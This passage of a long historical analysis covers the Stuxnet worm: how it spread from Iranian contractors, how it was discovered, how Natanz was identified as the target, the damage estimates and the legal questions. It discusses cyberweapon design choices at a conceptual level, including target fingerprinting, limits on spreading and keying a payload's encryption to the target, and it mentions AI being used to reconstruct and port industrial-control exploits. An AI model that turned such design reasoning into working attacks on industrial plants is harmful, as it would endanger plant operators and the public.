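On 24 April the worm passed from Behpajooh's network to one with the domain name MSCCO. Kaspersky concluded that this network most likely belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steel maker, which is also near Isfahan. The steel company had a huge number of computers and dealt with dozens of other businesses. Over the next two or three months the worm spread from there to thousands of machines, and by July this branch of the infection had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

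Symantec found that the March version accounted for 69 percent of the 12,000 recorded infections. Because that version has only one known starting point, about 8,300 infections trace back to one computer. The worm hardly spread when the makers infected Behpajooh in June 2009 or again in May 2010. The logs contain no sign that it left the company networks at Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed.

The March infection spread more widely than the May one, although the two versions of the worm were almost identical. Symantec suggested that the March infection might have begun in a department with looser security, or that the sample was unrepresentative. Time must also have mattered, since the March infection had 86 days to spread before the antivirus company in Belarus reported the worm, and the May one had only 35. But Kaspersky's explanation, that the worm chanced to reach a company with many contacts,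 fits the recorded route best. Much the same code could stay inside one firm or reach another continent, depending on whose network it entered next.

The makers could not have predicted that route in detail, but they could have foreseen the general risk because they picked companies whose staff travelled between industrial sites. The contacts that made a contractor useful for reaching Natanz also connected it to steelworks, power stations and oil companies.

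### 100,000 computers in 155 countries

The worldwide total comes from a different source. Symantec redirected traffic meant for the worm's command servers and counted the computers that sent it. By 29 September 2010 it had recorded about 100,000 infected computers, using more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries. About 60 percent of the computers were in Iran, which leaves roughly 40,000 elsewhere.

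The infections were very unevenly distributed. eWeek's *Stuxnet Worm* puts nearly 59 percent of the early infections in Iran, 18 percent in Indonesia and 8 percent in India. If the proportions were similar in September, the other countries together had about 15,000 infected computers, an average of around 100 each. The number of countries therefore exaggerates how common the worm was in most of them. The chain that Kaspersky published does not explain why Indonesia had so many infections.

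Symantec's count of about 100,000 infected computers is the best-supported figure, but it is probably too low. It missed computers that could not get online, including any inside Natanz, and those cleaned before monitoring began on 20 July. Iran's share is probably too low as well, because the country cut off contact with the servers in August while infections elsewhere were still being counted. Even so, Symantec's figures contradict Schneier's 2010 statement that Iran did not seem to have the most infections. Kaspersky later wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of infected computers but did not explain how it arrived at that number.

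The logs cover only about an eighth as many infections as the server count, and they come from copies that antivirus companies happened to obtain. Few of those copies date from June 2009, so the early versions may have spread more than they appear to have. Each copy also records only the route that led to it, not the infections that branched off that route. The 69 percent figure could change a good deal with a different sample. The starting points are more reliable, because the same few computers appear at the beginning of thousands of separate records.

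### The engineer's laptop

According to Sanger, officials told President Obama in the summer of 2010 that an error in the code had let the worm spread to an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges. The engineer then left Natanz and connected the computer to the internet. The worm did not detect that its environment had changed and began copying itself around the world. One briefer said they thought the Israelis had modified the code. Vice President Biden was angrier and more certain, saying, "They went too far." Sanger wrote that it was unclear who had introduced the error.

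Langner points out that the first step, taken literally, could not have happened, because an infected controller held only the payload and could not pass the worm to a computer. Larry Constantine, who helped design some of Siemens' programming tools, raised the same objection, and Schneier (2012) quoted him at length in *Another Stuxnet Post*.

One of Schneier's readers replied that the engineer's computer might have caught the worm from another infected computer on the same network. Constantine answered that this never happens, because engineers disconnect a computer from everything else before attaching it to a controller. Stuxnet's makers evidently expected otherwise, since the routine that set off several controllers together needed a Windows computer with a network connection to all of them. An engineer could also have picked up the worm from a USB stick or a project file. The officials,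 or Sanger, may have confused how the engineer's computer was infected and still been right that an infected laptop left the plant.

Stuxnet checked for particular equipment before it attacked, but analysts have described no check that limited its spread to Natanz. Such a check would have made little sense in the 2009 and 2010 versions, which started outside the plant and had to spread to get in. This makes it harder to defend the claim that the worm failed to detect its new surroundings.

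The worm also did not need the open internet to spread. Langner describes how a contractor's infected laptop could bring the worm to another client, such as a cement plant, and infect other contractors' laptops there. Some of these companies would have used virtual private networks, which connect distant computers as if they were in the same building. The worm could cross a continent this way while its code treated the connection as local. Constantine went further and denied that the worm had ever been widespread, but Symantec's count shows that it was. In a comment under Schneier's post, he acknowledged that he was not an expert on industrial security and might have some details wrong.

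### Into Natanz, not out of it

These technical objections weaken the officials' story, but the logs are better evidence because they record what the worm did. O Murchu explained their significance in a November 2014 blog post, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Five Iranian industrial automation companies were first Stuxnet victims* (2014). Every sample Symantec had seen originated outside Natanz, at companies that worked on industrial control systems. He concluded that the worm "did not escape from Natanz" and had instead spread into it. *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets rather than escape from it* (Grooten, 2014) drew the same conclusion from Symantec's and Kaspersky's findings.

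The starting points alone don't quite support that conclusion. If the worm had gone from Behpajooh into Natanz on a contractor's laptop, and another engineer had later carried it out on a second laptop, every copy descended from the second laptop would still list Behpajooh as its origin. Ruling this out requires checking the middle of the chain as well.

Kaspersky's reconstruction of the largest branch shows the worm passing from Behpajooh's network to the steel company's without going through Natanz, and then on to other businesses. The officials said the worm had escaped in the summer of 2010, shortly after a new variant went into Natanz, but the reconstruction shows that it had reached the steel company by 24 April.

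A laptop might still have carried some copies out of Natanz, since Symantec's collection is incomplete and probably lacks at least one version. But the worldwide spread can be explained without such a leak, and the published logs show no trace of one. O Murchu also concluded that the worm spread into Natanz. No public log shows it arriving there, so that conclusion rests on the choice of companies and the purpose of the code.

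The worm reached many organisations that its makers had no known reason to attack. It spread to them from the contractors its makers had infected, either on its way to the plant or while it still had no route in.

### An error or an accepted cost

Kaspersky also blamed "errors or design flaws" for the spread but did not identify any faulty code. The features that took the worm from Behpajooh to Belarus seem to have worked as its makers intended, so any mistake was probably in judging how far it would spread.

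Roel Schouwenberg, a Kaspersky researcher, suggested to Computerworld in 2010 that Stuxnet's makers had knowingly taken a risk. He guessed that the 2009 version had failed to reach its target, so they gave up some secrecy to make the next version spread better. O Murchu thought this possible but saw no clear sign of it in the code. The change from Autorun to the shortcut flaw fits the theory, although the makers could also have wanted to reach more of the plant after an early success. Schouwenberg added that they had little to lose if their own countries' infrastructure did not use Siemens controllers. He overlooked their secrecy, which they lost once the worm had spread widely enough for outsiders to find it.

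Langner's view seems to have changed. In 2012 the Langner Group thought that one of Sanger's sources was trying to blame someone else for an unanticipated side effect of a design feature. A year later Langner wrote that the attackers had clearly anticipated and accepted infections outside the target. His main evidence was that infected computers sent their names and addresses to the makers' servers. This shows that the makers wanted to know where the worm had gone, but not that they expected it to reach 155 countries. The small spread recorded for the 2009 version may have led them to expect much less.

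The makers could have set a tighter limit. Each copy already carried a list of the computers it had passed through, so they could have programmed it to stop spreading once that list reached a certain length. In the illustration above, a limit of five rounds would have held the total to 364 computers, however many sticks people used. But the worm might then have stopped before it reached the plant. The makers could not know how many computers it would have to pass through to get there, so they chose limits that would not stop it too soon.

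The dates in the spring of 2010 are the best evidence that the makers accepted infections outside the target. On 13 May, 19 days after the worm had moved from Behpajooh to the steel company, they infected Behpajooh for the third time, using a version almost identical to the one already spreading. Their servers were still working, so they could have seen reports from computers outside the five companies. Perhaps nobody was reading the reports closely, or the numbers were still small. Even so, people who regarded any infection outside the target as a serious failure would hardly have released nearly the same worm there again.

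Symantec described the infections beyond the intended targets both as unintentional side effects and as something the attackers may have considered necessary. Both can be true. The attackers probably did not want to infect an office in Indonesia, but they released a worm that could do so because they thought it would help them reach Natanz. They accepted that it would infect some outsiders and probably underestimated how many.

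This may also explain why officials called the spread an error. If one partner made the worm spread more aggressively without the other's full agreement, the second might well have described the result as a mistake in the code. The briefer's remark about an Israeli modification would fit that explanation, but it would also fit an attempt to shift the blame. The published logs and code don't show which government chose the new ways of spreading.

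## How it was discovered and what the captured code revealed

Every computer Stuxnet infected held a copy that somebody could find and study, but for more than two and a half years nobody recognised what they had. The sample of version 0.5 that reached VirusTotal in November 2007 looked much like a genuine, or at worst pirated, project for Siemens' software. According to Langner, the only odd thing about it was that it had no copyright notice or licence terms. Falliere and colleagues later searched Symantec's archive and found a copy from June 2009, so the company may have held the first known speed-attack version for up to a year without noticing.

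### Crashes on an Iranian customer's computers

The discovery of Stuxnet began when a customer in Iran asked the Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda for help with computers that crashed and restarted for no clear reason. Sergey Ulasen, who led a team of programmers there, described the case in Kaspersky's *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (2011), an interview he gave after changing employers. He first suspected a conflict between installed programs, but changed his mind when he learned that many other computers on the customer's network had the same trouble, including some with a fresh copy of Windows.

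VirusBlokAda's partner in Iran was a friend of Ulasen's and contacted him directly. It was a Saturday, a working day in Iran, and Ulasen spent much of a wedding party in the Belarusian woods on the phone with him, but they made no progress. On Monday, VirusBlokAda connected remotely to an infected computer and, after a great deal of effort, found the malware. Ulasen later wondered what would have happened if he and the partner had not known each other.

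He did not name the customer, so it is unclear whether the makers had chosen this network or the worm had reached it by chance. He blamed the crashes on the malware but did not explain how it caused them. Falliere and colleagues called Stuxnet "mostly bug-free", which is rare for malware, but the crashes led to its discovery.

### From a Windows worm to a controller attack

VirusBlokAda found that the worm used an unpatched flaw in Windows and that its drivers carried genuine digital certificates, which are meant to prove which company a file comes from. Ulasen tried to alert Microsoft and Realtek, the hardware company whose certificate the makers had stolen, but neither responded properly. He then published what he knew. The journalist Brian Krebs reported the story, and a researcher, Frank Boldewin, noticed the worm's connection to Siemens' industrial software. Ulasen reached the right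 people at Microsoft only when Andreas Marx of the testing laboratory AV-Test used his contacts there.

Most of the dates below come from Symantec.

| Date in 2010 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | VirusBlokAda reports the worm |
| 13 July | Symantec starts its investigation |
| 16 July | Microsoft issues an advisory on the shortcut flaw; Verisign revokes the Realtek certificate |
| 17 July | ESET finds a driver with a second stolen certificate, from JMicron |
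| 19 July | Siemens says it is investigating |
| 20 July | Symantec starts monitoring traffic to the worm's servers |
| 22 July | Verisign revokes the JMicron certificate |
| 2 August | Microsoft fixes the shortcut flaw |
| 6 August | Symantec reports that the worm changes the code on controllers |
| 14 September | Microsoft fixes the printing flaw |
| 30 September | Symantec publishes its full analysis |
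| November | Symantec identifies the drives that the speed attack looked for |

Another piece of malware had already used the Windows shortcut flaw in November 2008, and the magazine *Hakin9* had published details of the Windows printing flaw in April 2009. Microsoft had fixed neither, so both still counted as zero-days.

Early reports described Stuxnet as a spying tool that stole industrial designs. The server traffic showed that most infected computers were in Iran, but not the worm's purpose. The August finding made that purpose clearer. Krebs on Security (2010) quotes Symantec describing Stuxnet as the first publicly known rootkit for a controller. A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's code, in this case from engineers who inspect the controller's program.

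Running the worm in a laboratory revealed little about its payload. Symantec warned that most of its interesting behaviour would never occur on a test system, because the equipment it looked for was missing. The check for this equipment protected other factories, but it also hid the payload from analysts. An infected computer did keep requesting a block of data that exists on a controller only if Stuxnet has put it there. Langner saw these requests every five seconds in his laboratory and thought no specialist could miss them, although Symantec gives the interval as five minutes. Analysts had to read the payload's instructions to learn what it did.

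### Identifying Natanz

By the end of September, Falliere and colleagues had extracted all the controller code but still did not know the target. The code mostly set numbered addresses to particular values, and they could not tell from it whether an address belonged to a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt. They asked for help from anyone who had written large controller programs in several industries.

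According to Computable, Symantec also released parts of the code in early November, and a Dutch specialist in Profibus answered its appeal for help. His tips let Symantec work out that the devices the worm was counting were frequency converters from two makers, one of them in Tehran. Orla Cox, a Symantec manager quoted in IT Pro's *Researchers make Stuxnet breakthrough*, said uranium enrichment was one of the few industries that would run such devices at such high speeds.

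This was strong evidence, but it did not show which plant was the target. eWeek's *New Stuxnet Details May Shed Light on True Target* still mentioned Iran's first nuclear power station, which was about to start supplying electricity, among the reasons to suspect Iran was the target. Nuclear analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security thought Symantec had made "a legitimate case" that the worm could damage the type of centrifuge used at Natanz, but they wanted more confirmation.

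Langner and his team had downloaded a copy when rumours spread that Stuxnet was aimed at industrial systems. They concluded first that it had one specific target, and then that the target was the Iranian nuclear programme. He recalls that nobody wanted to believe this for months. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad made the idea easier to accept late in 2010, when he said that enemies had used software to cause problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", as quoted by the Institute for Science and International Security. He did not name Stuxnet or Natanz.

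### The valve attack left in the later versions

The best evidence came from the valve attack code in the 2009 and 2010 versions, which was incomplete and could not run. Symantec found that this code divided 164 devices into 15 groups. Group size rose from two devices in each of the first two groups to 24 in the tenth, then fell to four in the last. The code would have acted on devices in every group except the tenth.

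An enrichment cascade has this shape because less gas reaches the stages furthest from where fresh gas enters. The cascades at Natanz also had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, with gas entering at stage 10. A bottling line or pumping station would be very unlikely to match all of this by accident. Langner calls the dormant code "by far the best forensic evidence" of the target, and considers leaving it in the worm a security lapse by the attackers.

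Symantec was more cautious. When it published the whole layout in February 2011, it wrote only that the groups "could be" cascades, and it based that suggestion on what it knew of the speed attack. The numbers were much easier to interpret for someone who knew how Natanz was built, and Iran had made some of that information public. Langner's study reproduces official press photographs of Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit, in which a control room screen shows every centrifuge in a cascade as a green or grey dot.

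Without the dormant code for the valve attack, outsiders would have had a worm that searched for at least 33 fast drives in an unnamed plant. The infections in Iran and the drive maker's location in Tehran would still have suggested that Natanz was the target, but less strongly. Nobody has explained why the developers left the valve attack in. They may have meant to revive it, or the new team may not have bothered to remove it.

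The discovery of the later versions in 2010 also exposed version 0.5, and with it an operation that had been running since at least 2007. Langner thinks nobody might ever have recognised version 0.5 if its noisier successor had not drawn attention. When McDonald and colleagues described it in 2013, they could show the valve attack in working order, with the names of modules at Natanz.

### What a target description gives away

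Stuxnet had to find its target and attack it without help or further orders, so its makers had to include a description of the target and the plan of attack in every copy. The worm carried both to about 100,000 computers. By contrast, the wreckage of a remotely piloted drone that crashes on its way to a target need not show which building its crew meant to hit, because the crew can keep that information to themselves.

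The more precisely malware describes its target, the better it protects other plants, but the more anyone who reads the code can learn about the intended one. The valve attack's module names and stage sizes pointed clearly to Natanz, while the speed attack's looser conditions revealed less.

Fast16, sabotage malware older than Stuxnet, tampered with computer simulations of explosions. *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that it acted only when the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium, normally at about 19, gets that dense only under the shock of an implosion bomb, so this threshold was enough to separate nuclear weapons work from ordinary engineering.

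Captured code can go undeciphered for years. Reading such code requires knowledge of both the machinery and the software, a combination few people have. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade found the Fast16 sample in 2019. He and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, could not decipher it until they used AI, and they announced the result in April 2026. Stuxnet's 2007 sample also went more than five years without a public explanation.

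The makers could also have encrypted the payload with a key that the worm computed from the target's configuration, so that any other computer would have produced the wrong key. But the key would have required exact values, and Stuxnet accepted a range of configurations: 33 drives or more, 163 or 164 valves, and any of eight module names. The makers needed this flexibility because they did not know exactly what the worm would find. An analyst who suspected Natanz could also have tried the likely values one by one, so encryption would probably have delayed analysts without stopping them.

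### Did the code give others a blueprint?

In 2013, Langner warned that other attackers would copy Stuxnet. He thought people who offered the common reassurance that it fitted only one unusual plant were confusing the target with the method. WTOP News' *a landmark cyberattack is still a cautionary tale* (2026) still describes the code as a blueprint that "bad actors could follow". The table separates the general ideas from the details that would be of little use elsewhere.

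| Part of the operation | General idea | Specific to Natanz or to its time |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Infect contractors, who are easier to reach than the plant | The Iranian companies |
| Spreading | Use flaws in Windows | Flaws that Microsoft has since fixed |
| Taking over controllers | Go through the engineering computer | Two Siemens models and their configuration |
| Deceiving operators | Show them normal readings during the attack | The plant's own signals |
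| Causing damage | Start from a physical weakness in the process | Fragile rotors and gas under low pressure |

Stuxnet's ideas for attacking controllers were the most lasting. Langner points out that at this level it used legitimate product features rather than programming errors. A manufacturer can fix an error within weeks, but changing how its controllers accept programs may take years, and plants keep old equipment for a long time.

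The captured code did not include the hardest parts of the operation. Symantec estimated in 2010 that five to ten core developers had worked on it for about six months, not counting testers and managers. Version 0.5 had not yet been identified, so the true effort was probably much larger. The makers also needed secret information about the plant and somewhere to test the attack on real centrifuges. Langner agrees that this took a state's resources but argues that copycats would not need them, because they could target power stations or chemical plants, which use standard equipment in many places, and accept a cruder and less reliable attack.

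His argument shows that copying was possible, but the evidence that it happened is much weaker. The clearest reuse is in Duqu, malware that researchers discovered in 2011. Ulasen told Kaspersky that Duqu was based on Stuxnet's source code, the text its programmers wrote. A captured worm contains only the machine instructions produced from that text, so whoever made Duqu probably had access to the source code. The code that Stuxnet shares with Flame also suggests that developers cooperated, as SecurityWeek describes, rather than that outsiders copied from a captured sample.

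No well-documented case exists of anyone but Stuxnet's makers using its controller code to attack a plant. It is harder to tell whether other attackers borrowed its ideas. The malware that attacked the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 also loaded unauthorized code onto them, but its makers wrote it for a different manufacturer's equipment than Stuxnet targeted. They may have learned from Stuxnet or worked out the same approach by studying the controllers.

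Langner also speculated that some of the makers came to see advantages in exposure, since a state cannot display a cyberweapon at a military parade. If so, they knowingly accepted that others would study the malware. He admitted that no outsider knows whether they thought this way.

### The 2026 reconstruction

In September 2026 an unidentified researcher published a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code. Tom's Hardware's *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code, publishes it on Github* reports that others can compile the code but that it needs Windows XP or 7. To see the payload act, they would also need Siemens' software and ideally the hardware.

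The role of AI is less certain. Amir (2026), in *How the mighty have fallen*, attributes the reconstruction to AI and publicly available decompiled code (machine instructions that a program has translated back into readable code), but puts a question mark after the claim. The method is plausible, because Zorz (2026), in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, reports that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for the messaging program Slack, Apple's Finder and a known piece of espionage malware from their finished versions.

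The reconstruction added little knowledge about the attack. Symantec had published the equipment check, the waiting times and the commands to the drives by February 2011, and researchers had been exchanging copies of the worm since 2010. But source code is much easier to follow and change than machine instructions, so people with less skill can now study the worm or adapt parts of it. They would still have to find their own way into a plant, learn how its machinery fails and test the result. Historians gain less than they might hope, because a reconstruction cannot restore the makers' comments or show, for example, why they wrote a 297-day rule that could never matter.

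An experiment from the same month gives some idea of how much AI helps in adapting an attack to different equipment. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used the AI model Claude to adapt an attack on one WAGO controller to another WAGO model. The work was cheap by the standards of 2010, but it ended by permanently disabling the controller. That might satisfy an attacker who only wants to stop a plant, but Stuxnet's makers needed controllers that kept working normally between attacks, for months, in front of the engineers who ran them.

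## What it damaged inside and outside the target

The captured code showed what Stuxnet would do to a centrifuge cascade that matched its fingerprint, but not how often it did so. The main public evidence of how often comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency's quarterly reports. When the trouble with the centrifuges began in 2009, nobody outside the operation had heard of the worm.

### About 1,000 centrifuges

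Albright and colleagues concluded from the agency's reports that Iran had taken about 1,000 centrifuges out of service and replaced them in late 2009 or early 2010. Their figure is the one usually quoted for the damage. The trouble was mainly in A26, the second module Iran built, which had 2,952 centrifuges in 18 cascades.

| Date | Cascades enriching | Under vacuum, without gas | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
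| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Late January 2010 | 6 | 1 (by subtraction) | 11 |

The figure of 1,000 broken centrifuges is an uncertain estimate. The 11 disconnected cascades had held 1,804, but some of those may still have worked. Officials told Sanger that when a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage. The inspectors' cameras showed some wreckage, but also showed that the Iranians had carted away machines that seemed to be working well. Removing working machines disrupted the plant, but Iran could have put them back later.

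Officials close to the agency told Albright and colleagues that up to 10 percent of the centrifuges could fail in a year. The plant had 8,692 installed at its peak in November 2009, so about 870 failures a year would have been normal. But the 11 cascades went out of service within about ten weeks, and the same rate would produce only about 170 failures in that time. If the machines had been failing since August, the expected number would be over 400, and the excess would be smaller. Even so, technicians normally replaced broken centrifuges one at a time while the cascade kept running, so routine failures would not have emptied most of a module.

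The main rival explanation is that A26 contained badly made centrifuges. Albright and colleagues thought this possible, but found it odd that Iran would build its second module worse than its first and that the faults would take so long to appear. The timing fits Stuxnet better. The first known speed-attack version infected an Iranian contractor in June 2009. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". He also said Iran had stopped it before it did any harm, which is hard to reconcile with the state of A26.

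All but one of the cascades in the first module, A24, kept enriching. Either Iran quickly replaced whatever broke there, or the worm never attacked the module, perhaps because its drives came from makers that Stuxnet didn't target. Stuxnet probably caused much of the damage in A26, but the number of broken centrifuges could be several hundred higher or lower than 1,000.

### The winter of 2009 or the summer of 2010

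Sanger dates the loss of almost 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning to the summer of 2010, after the worm had become public. His numbers match the inspectors' figures, but for an earlier period. According to *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011), the number of centrifuges enriching uranium reached 5,000 in the spring of 2009, fell below 4,000 by late 2009 or early 2010, and began to rise again in late 2010.

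By the summer of 2010 only about 4,000 centrifuges were enriching, so losing another 1,000 would have left about 3,000. The published accounts of the inspectors' figures describe no such fall. Sanger calls the loss temporary, so Iran might have lost that many and replaced them between two inspections. More likely, he or his sources misdated the winter's losses to the summer.

Enrichment at Natanz stopped for up to a week in November 2010, and Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) speculated that Stuxnet was the reason. Iran did not explain the halt, which could also have given it a chance to clean its computers.

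If the winter date is right, the 2009 version did the best-documented damage before the makers compiled the March 2010 version, which accounted for most of the recorded infections. The worm's wide spread therefore came after that damage.

### More uranium from fewer machines

While centrifuges were going out of service, the plant's output of enriched uranium rose. Albright and Walrond measured performance in separative work units, which express how much enrichment a machine does. The average centrifuge produced a little over 0.5 units a year in the early summer of 2009 and about 0.9 in the winter. A rough calculation gives the effect on the whole plant:

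5,000 centrifuges × 0.52 = 2,600 units a year

4,000 centrifuges × 0.9 = 3,600 units a year

Fewer centrifuges were doing over a third more work. Albright and Walrond suggest that the centrifuges that kept running, mostly in the older module, had always been better than the ones that failed. But shutting down poor machines would raise only the average output, not the total, so the remaining machines must have improved as well. Iran may have given them more attention, since Albright and colleagues suspected that operators prioritized replacing broken machines in the cascades that were still enriching.

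Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, used the agency's data in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She called the evidence of the worm's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and judged the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes her conclusion that there was no setback during the period of the supposed attack, though she allowed that output might otherwise have grown faster. The difference could have been large, since another 1,000 centrifuges working at the winter's rate would have added 900 units a year, or a quarter of the plant's output.

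Production figures from that winter would also miss any damage that appeared later. By August 2011 the average had fallen to 0.74 units, and over the preceding year Iran had needed about 5,860 centrifuges to produce what 4,820 would have produced the year before. Albright and Walrond thought Stuxnet might have shortened the machines' lives by running them at the wrong speeds. They also listed ageing, poor manufacture and problems in the newer cascades, and the public data cannot separate these causes.

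### Weeks or years of delay

Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme range from none to five years or more. Kaspersky suggested five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Sanger reports that the Obama administration internally estimated 18 months to two years, although some experts inside and outside the government doubted this because enrichment had recovered. Langner estimated two years. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a 2017 Belfer Center paper by Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University, put the delay at less than three months.

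Part of the disagreement is about what to count. If a plant of 5,000 centrifuges loses 1,000 for a year, it loses a fifth of a year's output, or about 2.4 months. That is close to Slayton's figure, whatever method she used. Measuring growth gives a longer estimate. The number of centrifuges enriching reached 5,000 in the spring of 2009 and did not pass that level until late 2010 or early 2011, roughly 18 months or more later. The officials did not explain their estimate to Sanger, but they may have had this stall in mind. Attributing the whole stall to Stuxnet would overstate the worm's effect, because the IR-1 had many other problems.

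Langner thought Stuxnet's limited damage was intentional. He called it a "low-yield weapon", meant to wear out Iran's centrifuges and its engineers' confidence over a long period. He thought destroying every operating centrifuge at once would have delayed Iran no longer than the two years he estimated for Stuxnet, because Iran had about 5,000 more ready. He compared this with Pakistan, which lost 4,000 centrifuges in an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb.

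The Institute for Science and International Security thought Iran had less to spare. Iran Times quotes it as saying that the centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed were "more significant than the number would imply", given how few Iran could build. Langner's figure of 5,000 spares is close to the number of centrifuges installed at Natanz but not enriching. He therefore seems to have counted idle machines as spares, though some may have been idle because they did not work.

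Stuxnet's makers had modest hopes, at least at first. One participant told Sanger that the aim was to "throw a little sand in the gears" and buy time. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, concluded that such attacks can add marginally to the power of strong states. The Cato Institute quotes Lindsay's judgement that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate", and adds that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. The worm therefore did not stop the programme, but the stockpile figures give little indication of how much it slowed enrichment, since a plant running at half speed would also add to its stockpile every year.

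Barzashka went further and argued that Stuxnet may have helped Iran, because it made the Iranians guard their plants more carefully while other governments believed the programme had suffered a major setback and left it to progress quietly. But the Americans wanted to persuade Israel not to bomb Natanz, and if the operation did that, its main effect would not appear in any count of centrifuges. Testing either claim would require records of what the governments involved believed and considered doing, which remain secret.

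### Infections at other plants

Siemens was the company most likely to hear of damage outside Iran, because it had supplied the controllers. In a statement in Control Global's *Siemens Updates News on Stuxnet Virus*, Siemens said that 15 plants had reported infections between mid-July and late August 2010. It knew of no effect on production at any of them, and all had removed the worm. The plants included chemical and power plants, according to The Local's *Cyber worm found at German industrial plants*, and their operators kept control and did not have to shut anything down. Five of the 15 companies were headquartered in Germany, although DW (2010) described all the plants as German.

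Slides from Siemens (2021) report 24 infected computers with its automation software, more than 10,000 other infected computers, and no damaged plants known to the company as of 22 September 2010. These figures support the view that the payload stayed inactive outside the target. But they depended on customer reports, and a spokesman quoted in SC Media's *Stuxnet should serve as wake up call say experts* said Siemens had received no reports of infected industrial plants in Iran. Its count of zero damaged plants therefore left out Natanz. If the speed attack had wrecked some vacuum pumps in another factory while the display showed a normal speed, the owner might not have connected the failure with a computer worm.

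Companies also had little reason to publicise an infection. The American oil company Chevron found Stuxnet on its network in 2010, but this became widely known only in November 2012, when Chevron told the *Wall Street Journal*. The company said the worm had done no damage.

Removing the worm took work even where it had not attacked anything. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that an infection could make many changes to a computer and possibly to the controllers attached to it. The recommended removal tool could leave altered files behind, including project files for Siemens' display software. A careful plant operator would also have had to check those files and the controllers.

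Nobody has published a total for this work. If each of the roughly 100,000 infected computers had taken one hour, the total would equal about 55 people working full time for a year. This is only an illustration, since antivirus software could clean an office computer in minutes and checking a plant might take days. Slayton's cost estimates cover only the attackers and Iran. According to ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, she put the attackers' spending at hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's at tens of millions.

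The operation also left other computer users exposed to the software flaws it used. Telling Microsoft about the shortcut flaw, which other malware had already exploited, would have protected those users but closed one of the worm's routes into Natanz. Slayton argues that governments that secretly stockpile such flaws leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including their own.

The shortcut flaw was public for weeks before Microsoft fixed it. Automation World's *Siemens Updates Response to Virus Attack* records the company's advice to customers not to use any USB sticks. This was awkward for plants with an air gap, where engineers rely on sticks to move files. At the same time, an unknown attacker flooded several mailing lists for industrial security specialists with traffic and knocked at least one offline, which made it harder for plants to share advice when they most needed it.

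No one measured, or at least no one published, how many controllers the worm infected, how many rotors broke during an attack, how much working time its victims lost, or how often others exploited the same flaws. The absence of known damage outside Iran is reassuring, but it largely reflects a lack of reports, and no public study of the infected companies looked for unexplained machine failures.

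### Does an infection count as an attack?

In the law of armed conflict, the principle of distinction requires fighters to direct attacks only at military targets, not at civilians or civilian property. The law also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A separate rule, proportionality, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage anticipated.

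These rules apply only during an armed conflict, and in 2010 neither the United States nor Israel was openly at war with Iran. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by international legal experts first published in 2013 at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, records that its experts disagreed on whether the damage at Natanz was enough to make the operation an armed conflict. The rules are still useful for judging whether a weapon like Stuxnet could be discriminate.

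The manual defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The sabotage of the centrifuges fits this definition, but copying the worm onto an office computer in Indonesia, where it only tried to spread, does not. The experts disagreed about cases in between. Most thought that a loss of function counts as damage if restoring it requires replacing physical parts, and some would also count a loss that requires reinstalling the operating system.

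On the wider view, some infections come closer to being attacks. The crashes that led to the worm's discovery went beyond the presence of a file, but the makers probably did not expect them, so the crashes were hardly an attack on the computers' owner. An infection also took some control away from the computer's owner. *Stuxnet Analysis*, by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, notes that the attacker could usually control an infected system remotely.

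Most of the experts thought that planting dormant code set to cause damage when a condition is met is already an attack, even if the condition never occurs. Others thought the attack begins only when the code activates. On the majority's view, the attack on a cascade had begun by the time the payload was on its controller, perhaps two weeks before any rotor changed speed. This does not mean that every infected office was under attack, because the makers did not intend the payload to act there.

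The manual treats Stuxnet as an example of malware that spreads widely through civilian systems but damages only specific enemy equipment, and therefore does not break the ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects. That conclusion is sound for the valve attack but weaker for the speed attack, which could have damaged another plant with the right drives, although such a match was very unlikely.

The spreading still matters under another rule, which requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, not only attacks. The makers could have limited how many computers each copy passed through and considered whether they needed a more infectious version at all after the losses in A26. They may not have known how much of that damage the worm had caused, and the law judges planners by what they could reasonably expect rather than by the outcome. In hindsight, though, most of the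 recorded infections led to no damage to the target that outsiders can confirm.

### Was Stuxnet unusually restrained?

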